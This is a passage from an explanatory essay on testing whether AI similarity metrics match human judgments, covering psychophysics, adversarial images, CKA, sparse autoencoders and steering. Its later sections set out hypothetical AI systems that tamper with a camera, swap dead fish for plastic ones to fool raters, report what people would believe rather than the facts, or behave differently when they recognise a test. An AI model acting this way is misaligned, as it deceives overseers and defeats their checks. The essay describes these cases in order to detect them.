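These metamers show what a network is insensitive to, but not how much a picture can change before people notice. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly. The experiment altered a photograph along nine directions, three each from an early, a middle and a late layer of an adversarially trained network. In each trial, participants saw the original and an altered version for a fifth of a second each, then a repeat of one of them, and said which it matched. The program used each answer to set the strength of the next alteration, and generated the new picture during the experiment.

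People were less sensitive to changes in the network's low-level features than to changes in its high-level ones. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network matches people less well at low levels, where it registers differences that people don't see. This result and the finding that late-stage metamers are the least recognizable can both hold, because metamers test whether people see differences that the network ignores, while MAME tests whether people see differences that the network registers. A network could ignore too many differences mainly at its late stages and register too many mainly at its early ones.

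The comparison between layers also depends on how one makes changes in different features comparable. Kamao and colleagues scaled each direction by how much it varied across 1,000 natural pictures, which is reasonable but not the only option. They used one network and only features that summarize texture over the whole picture, so the result may not hold for shape or object identity.

### Errors in the human judge

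All these tests rely on people to say which answer is right, but constructed pictures can mislead people too. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used neural networks to alter the same photograph in two ways, for example toward "cat" and toward "truck". They showed people both versions with no time limit and asked which looked more like a cat, or more like a truck, even if the photograph showed neither. When no color value changed by more than 2 levels, people chose the version altered toward the named object 52% of the time. A network that had not been used to make the alterations chose that version 85.3% of the time.

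The effect on people is small, but their answers depended on the question, so they were not simply choosing the more distorted picture. Asking more people does not remove a shared bias. If each person independently has a 52% chance of choosing the favored version, a majority of 1,001 people will choose it about 90% of the time. However, participants made few errors when naming what a single altered picture showed, even with changes of up to 16 levels, so the bias matters much more for close comparisons than for obvious ones.

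Larger alterations can change what people see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to alter photographs of animals, which people then sorted into nine categories. With alterations of size 30, a typical change of about 20 brightness levels out of 255, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the photographs were altered toward a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Equally large alterations from an ordinary network had little effect. Alterations of size 30 are many times larger than those in the attacks on DreamSim, so people may well notice that something has changed.

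An earlier study, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images fell to near chance under better controls. It attributed much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as color. Such guessing is a good reason to distrust experiments that offer people only a few convenient answers. It explains Gaziv and colleagues' result less well, because their participants always had the same nine options and the networks could be used to steer their choices toward any of the nine.

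As with the dog-like cat described earlier, it isn't always clear that people are wrong. If nearly everyone sees a bird in an altered photograph of a dog, it may be a picture of a bird. Testers who kept the original could use the altered version to detect a judgment predictor, which would report the bird, but a picture that began as random noise has no original to check against.

This test is fair only if the altered photograph still contains enough evidence of the dog. Adversarially trained networks would probably fail it, since Gaziv and colleagues found that they make mistakes similar to people's, though people typically needed alterations about twice as large.

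### What passing would establish

A clear failure on one of these tests shows that a metric is wrong somewhere, provided that the human answer is right. Passing is much weaker evidence that the metric is right. If testers run 1,000 independent searches from random starting pictures and none finds an error, they can be 95% confident, by the same calculation as for random triplets, that fewer than about 0.3% of such searches would find one. This bound applies only to searches with the same method, effort and kind of starting point. R-LPIPS, for example, held up much better against its developers' attack than against a later one.

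Testers can check whether their own attack is too weak. Croce and colleagues ran theirs for more steps and tried another that did not use the network's internal calculations. Neither change revealed substantially more errors. They also confirmed that large enough alterations reduced the score to zero. These results make it less likely that the distances seemed robust only because the attack was weak, but they do not rule out a better attack. A proof like LipSim's does rule one out, but so far only for very small alterations.

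A metric could pass every attack and metamer test and still have the wrong distances between different things, such as placing a dog closer to a truck than to a fish. Both tests mostly concern pairs whose distance should be close to zero, or is close to zero according to the model. Detecting other errors would require a search for triplets on which the metric and people disagree, as AligNet's developers did for two models. Kamao and colleagues' method of adjusting pictures after each answer might allow such a search to use people's judgments directly. But every step would need a human answer, while an AI system could query its own metric millions of times.

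## Inspecting and altering a model's internal representations

The tests described so far need someone who knows the right answer. This makes it very hard to detect a judgment predictor, which differs from the intended metric only where people are wrong or cannot judge. Looking inside the system might reveal the difference.

### Direct translators and human simulators

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system's predictor works out what each plan would do and what a camera would then show, and the system chooses plans whose predicted video looks good to people. One such plan might tamper with the camera so that a theft doesn't show. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form, but people who see only the video would not know about it.

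One remedy is to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply training answers only for events they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video. The two have the same training loss if people make no mistakes. Otherwise, the human simulator has a lower loss because it copies their mistakes.

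A learned distance could work like a human simulator, which predicts people's judgments. Suppose a system has to clean an aquarium with small side effects. Its designers train it to rate the change from 0 to 10, using ratings from people who compare photographs of the tank before and after. In the training cases, dead fish visibly float, so a human simulator and a direct translator both rate their death as 9. The system then considers a plan that kills the fish and replaces them with lifelike plastic ones. The direct translator still rates the change as 9 because the predictor represents the fish as dead, but the human simulator rates it as 0 because the photographs look the same. If plastic fish had already fooled the raters in 20 of 10,000 training cases, the direct translator would have 20 errors when compared with their ratings, and the human simulator would have none.

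More cameras or better-informed raters would catch this particular plan. Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on such measures, because a more capable system could find plans that defeat them too. Testers could also stage cases in which they know about the plastic fish and the raters don't. But if the reporter is trained on those cases, it could learn to predict what the testers believe.

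Christiano and colleagues chose questions with factual answers, such as where the diamond is. A human-concept distance also depends on how much people care about each difference, so a direct translator would have to report what people would say if they knew the relevant facts. People's judgments of cases they understand could show how much each difference matters to them, but the facts would have to come from the predictor's internal state.

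### What similarity scores can miss

The simplest way to inspect a system is to compare its representations with those of people or another model, using a score such as CKA. Chance can inflate these scores, as described earlier, and they have other problems that shuffling the data doesn't fix.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving a single item far enough can bring the CKA between two otherwise identical sets of representations close to zero. Suppose two models both place five animals at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a line. Moving the second animal to 1,000 in one model lowers the CKA from 1 to 0.12.

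They also retrained an image classifier to change the CKA between its own layers while keeping its outputs nearly the same. Its accuracy was 85.9% at first, 85.5% after they made all the layers look similar, and 85.4% after they made them look different. They could also make the table of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot. In the classifier whose layers all looked similar, the representations of many pictures from one class had moved far away from the rest. They did not reject CKA, since such shifts need not occur in many applications. But a high score is weak evidence if developers trained the model to raise it, or if nobody knows how they trained it. CKA can also be too low. Shi and colleagues prove that two representations can agree on the order of all distances but have a CKA near zero.

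In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted random noise to raise its similarity score with recordings from monkeys' brains. As the score rose, they checked whether the noise contained the information that the monkeys needed for their task, such as whether to attend to color or to motion. With the similarity measure CKA, the score could come close to 1 while much of this information was still missing. A good score on the same recordings ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure.

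CKA does this because it gives the most weight to whatever varies most. Suppose a reference system stores how animal-like a thing is and whether it is alive, and the first property has ten times the variance of the second. A copy that leaves out the second property still has a CKA of 10/√(10² + 1²), or 0.995. Its angular Procrustes similarity, which is found by rotating one set of representations to fit the other and measuring the remaining angle, would be about 0.8. In the recordings Cloos and colleagues used to compare the two measures, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse.

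The properties that vary most in a representation may not be the ones that matter most to what the system does. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to detect two yes-or-no properties of its input, one simple and the other a complicated combination of inputs. It detected both perfectly on new data, but in its last layer before the output, the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complex one for about 5%. The average squared distance between two items is proportional to the variance, so the simple property also contributed about ten times as much to that average.

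This happens partly because networks learn simple properties first. When the researchers trained a network on the complex property first, the gap narrowed. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, found that how common a feature is in the data also matters. Networks can also represent complex properties in several ways that don't match each other, so networks trained on the same complex tasks sometimes looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on simple tasks.

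A system could therefore always encode whether the fish are alive, even though its raw distance hardly changes when they die. Designers could correct this by giving the property more weight, but they would have to find it first. A single similarity score does not identify it. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* that a dog may be closer to a cow than to a car because of animacy, naturalness, size or shape. Their method breaks a table of similarities into separate dimensions with no negative scores. In simulations, it detected much more often than representational similarity analysis the properties that contributed little to the overall similarity.

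### Sparse autoencoders and the geometry of concepts

Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for finding such properties inside language models. A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the model's representation x as a sum of features,

x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …

where Dᵢ is a fixed direction for feature i, and zᵢ, which is never negative, is the strength of that feature in x. Training reduces the difference between the two sides plus a penalty for using many features at once. There may be thousands of features, but only a few are active for any one input. For a sentence about a dog on a road, these might include one for animals and one for roads. Nobody specifies the features in advance, so researchers name each one after looking at the texts that activate it most.

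Features that lie close together often seem related. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that features that tend to be active together also cluster in space, far more than they would if their positions were random. Features for mathematics and computer code, for example, form their own "lobe". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) looked directly at a language model's representations of colors, ages, temperatures and days. These lay on smooth curves and surfaces, where nearby points had similar meanings.

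These findings suggest that the models have some human-like neighborhoods, but people chose the concepts and judged which features looked related. A label based on the strongest examples can also be wrong. For example, the "animal" dimension described earlier also responded to cages. Clustering features that are active together does not depend on labels, but it would put a dog close to a leash.

The features depend partly on the method used to find them. Bhalla and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders tend to split a continuous concept such as temperature into separate features for different ranges, with several redundant features for some ranges. Another training run may divide the concept differently. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identified a group of features, about 1% of those in use, that almost never recurred in another run. Removing them disrupted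 the models 2 to 66 times as much as expected from their number. In the worst cases, a tester who examined only the most important features would mostly see features specific to one run.

Ratings from people who have never seen the model provide a more independent check. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, used pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel", to define directions in language models' word embeddings. The positions of words along these directions correlated highly with people's ratings of the words. The positions along all the directions also reduced to about three dimensions, much as human ratings do. This is good evidence that the models share dimensions with people, though the models could have learned these dimensions from how people write. The study does not show how much weight the models give each dimension.

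### Changing a dimension and predicting the answers

A model may represent a property without using it, so changing the property and observing the effect gives stronger evidence of use than finding it does. The toy model in the first section gave dog (3, 1), fish (2, 0) and truck (0, 3), where the first number is how animal-like a thing is and the second is how much road surrounds it. It picks the truck as the odd one out. If the model uses the first number as a measure of how animal-like things are, cutting that number to a third should make it pick the fish, because the dot product for dog and fish falls from 6 to 0.67 while the one for dog and truck stays at 3. For a triplet of dog, truck and a car at (0, 2), the model should still pick the dog. If the change alters the first answer but not the second, that supports the label much better than a correlation does.

 

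Some experiments described earlier removed dimensions from an embedding that researchers had fitted to a network's choices. Because the embedding is only a summary of the network, these experiments show which dimensions help predict the choices, but not what the network itself uses. Changing the network itself can give surprising results. In an example from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), removing the feature that ranked highest by association barely changed the probability that a language model assigned to the word "Turkish". Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, even though it changed the model's internal numbers much less.

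Other interventions work as predicted. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the model's representations for each answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for its output probabilities, then compared distances between answers in the two spaces. The table shows how distances between the representations correlate with distances along the output curve.

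| Task | Distance along the internal curve | Straight-line internal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Straight lines do worse because they cut across the curve. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, the distance along the circle from Monday to Thursday is three times the distance from Monday to Tuesday, but the straight-line distance is only 2.2 times as long. A tester who uses straight-line distances could conclude that a model has the wrong metric when its distances along the curve are right.

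Wurgaft and colleagues then replaced the model's representation with points between two answers. When they followed the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order, but along a straight line it jumped between days that are not adjacent. This is good evidence that the model uses the curve to produce its answers. But the output distances came from the model's own probabilities, and nobody disputes the order of days, so the experiment provides little evidence about concepts whose similarity people have to judge.

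Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, ran a test closer to what designers need. They used 46 round things, 25 artifacts and 21 fruits or vegetables, with similar ranges of size in both groups. The task was to judge which of two things was more similar to a third. By kind, an orange is closer to a pumpkin than to a baseball, but by size it is closer to the baseball. The researchers tried to make three language models judge by kind or by size, either with written instructions or by changing their internal representations. They fitted an embedding to each set of 2,500 answers and compared it with embeddings of human answers.

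The internal changes consistently produced fewer correct answers than the written instructions did. For kind, the models' embeddings correlated with people's at 0.76 to 0.82 after instructions and at 0.26 to 0.66 after internal changes. For size, the correlations after instructions were only 0.34 to 0.63, not clearly better than after internal changes. A sparse autoencoder, which could be tested on only one model, reached 0.56.

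Studdiford and colleagues suggest that methods like these may find components that don't cause the model's behavior. The components could also be right but the changes too crude, since Bhalla and colleagues argue that altering a single feature can push a representation off the curve where it normally lies. Either way, researchers could still set the weights of a human-concept distance better by asking these models than by altering their internal representations. The models were fairly small, and better methods might be more effective on newer ones.

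### Detecting a judgment predictor

In the aquarium example, testers could distinguish the two kinds of reporter by changing the predictor's internal state from "the fish are alive" to "the fish are dead and plastic ones have replaced them", while keeping the predicted photograph the same. A direct translator's rating should rise from 0 to 9, while a human simulator's should stay at 0 because it depends only on what people would see.

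Testers who alter a model's internal state have to predict the direction in which its rating will change, and check that irrelevant changes, such as to the temperature of the room, have little effect. A change in the rating is not enough by itself. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses this state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, so that its answers change with the state without reporting it.

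For the test, testers must also find where the predictor represents whether the fish are alive, without relying on the reporter. They could look for this in cases they understand, but the predictor might represent an undetectable replacement differently. In principle, a system could even hide the property completely. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Someone inspecting the system's internal numbers would then learn almost nothing about what it was computing. There is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to produce this, but the example shows that failing to find a property does not prove its absence.

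Even a direct translator might not show which distance the system uses when it acts. The aquarium system could report 9 for the plastic fish when asked and still choose that plan, because its planner uses a different distance that ignores whether fish are alive. To test for this, designers could reduce the weight that the system internally gives to whether fish are alive, then observe its ratings and plans. If only the ratings change, the ratings and plans probably depend on different distances.

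Neither Studdiford and colleagues nor Wurgaft and colleagues tested this, since they measured answers and predictions but not choices of action. A test would need to include plans where the property makes a difference, because two distances can favor the same plan in easy cases. It would also need to cover the system's ordinary work, in case the system plans differently when it recognizes a test.
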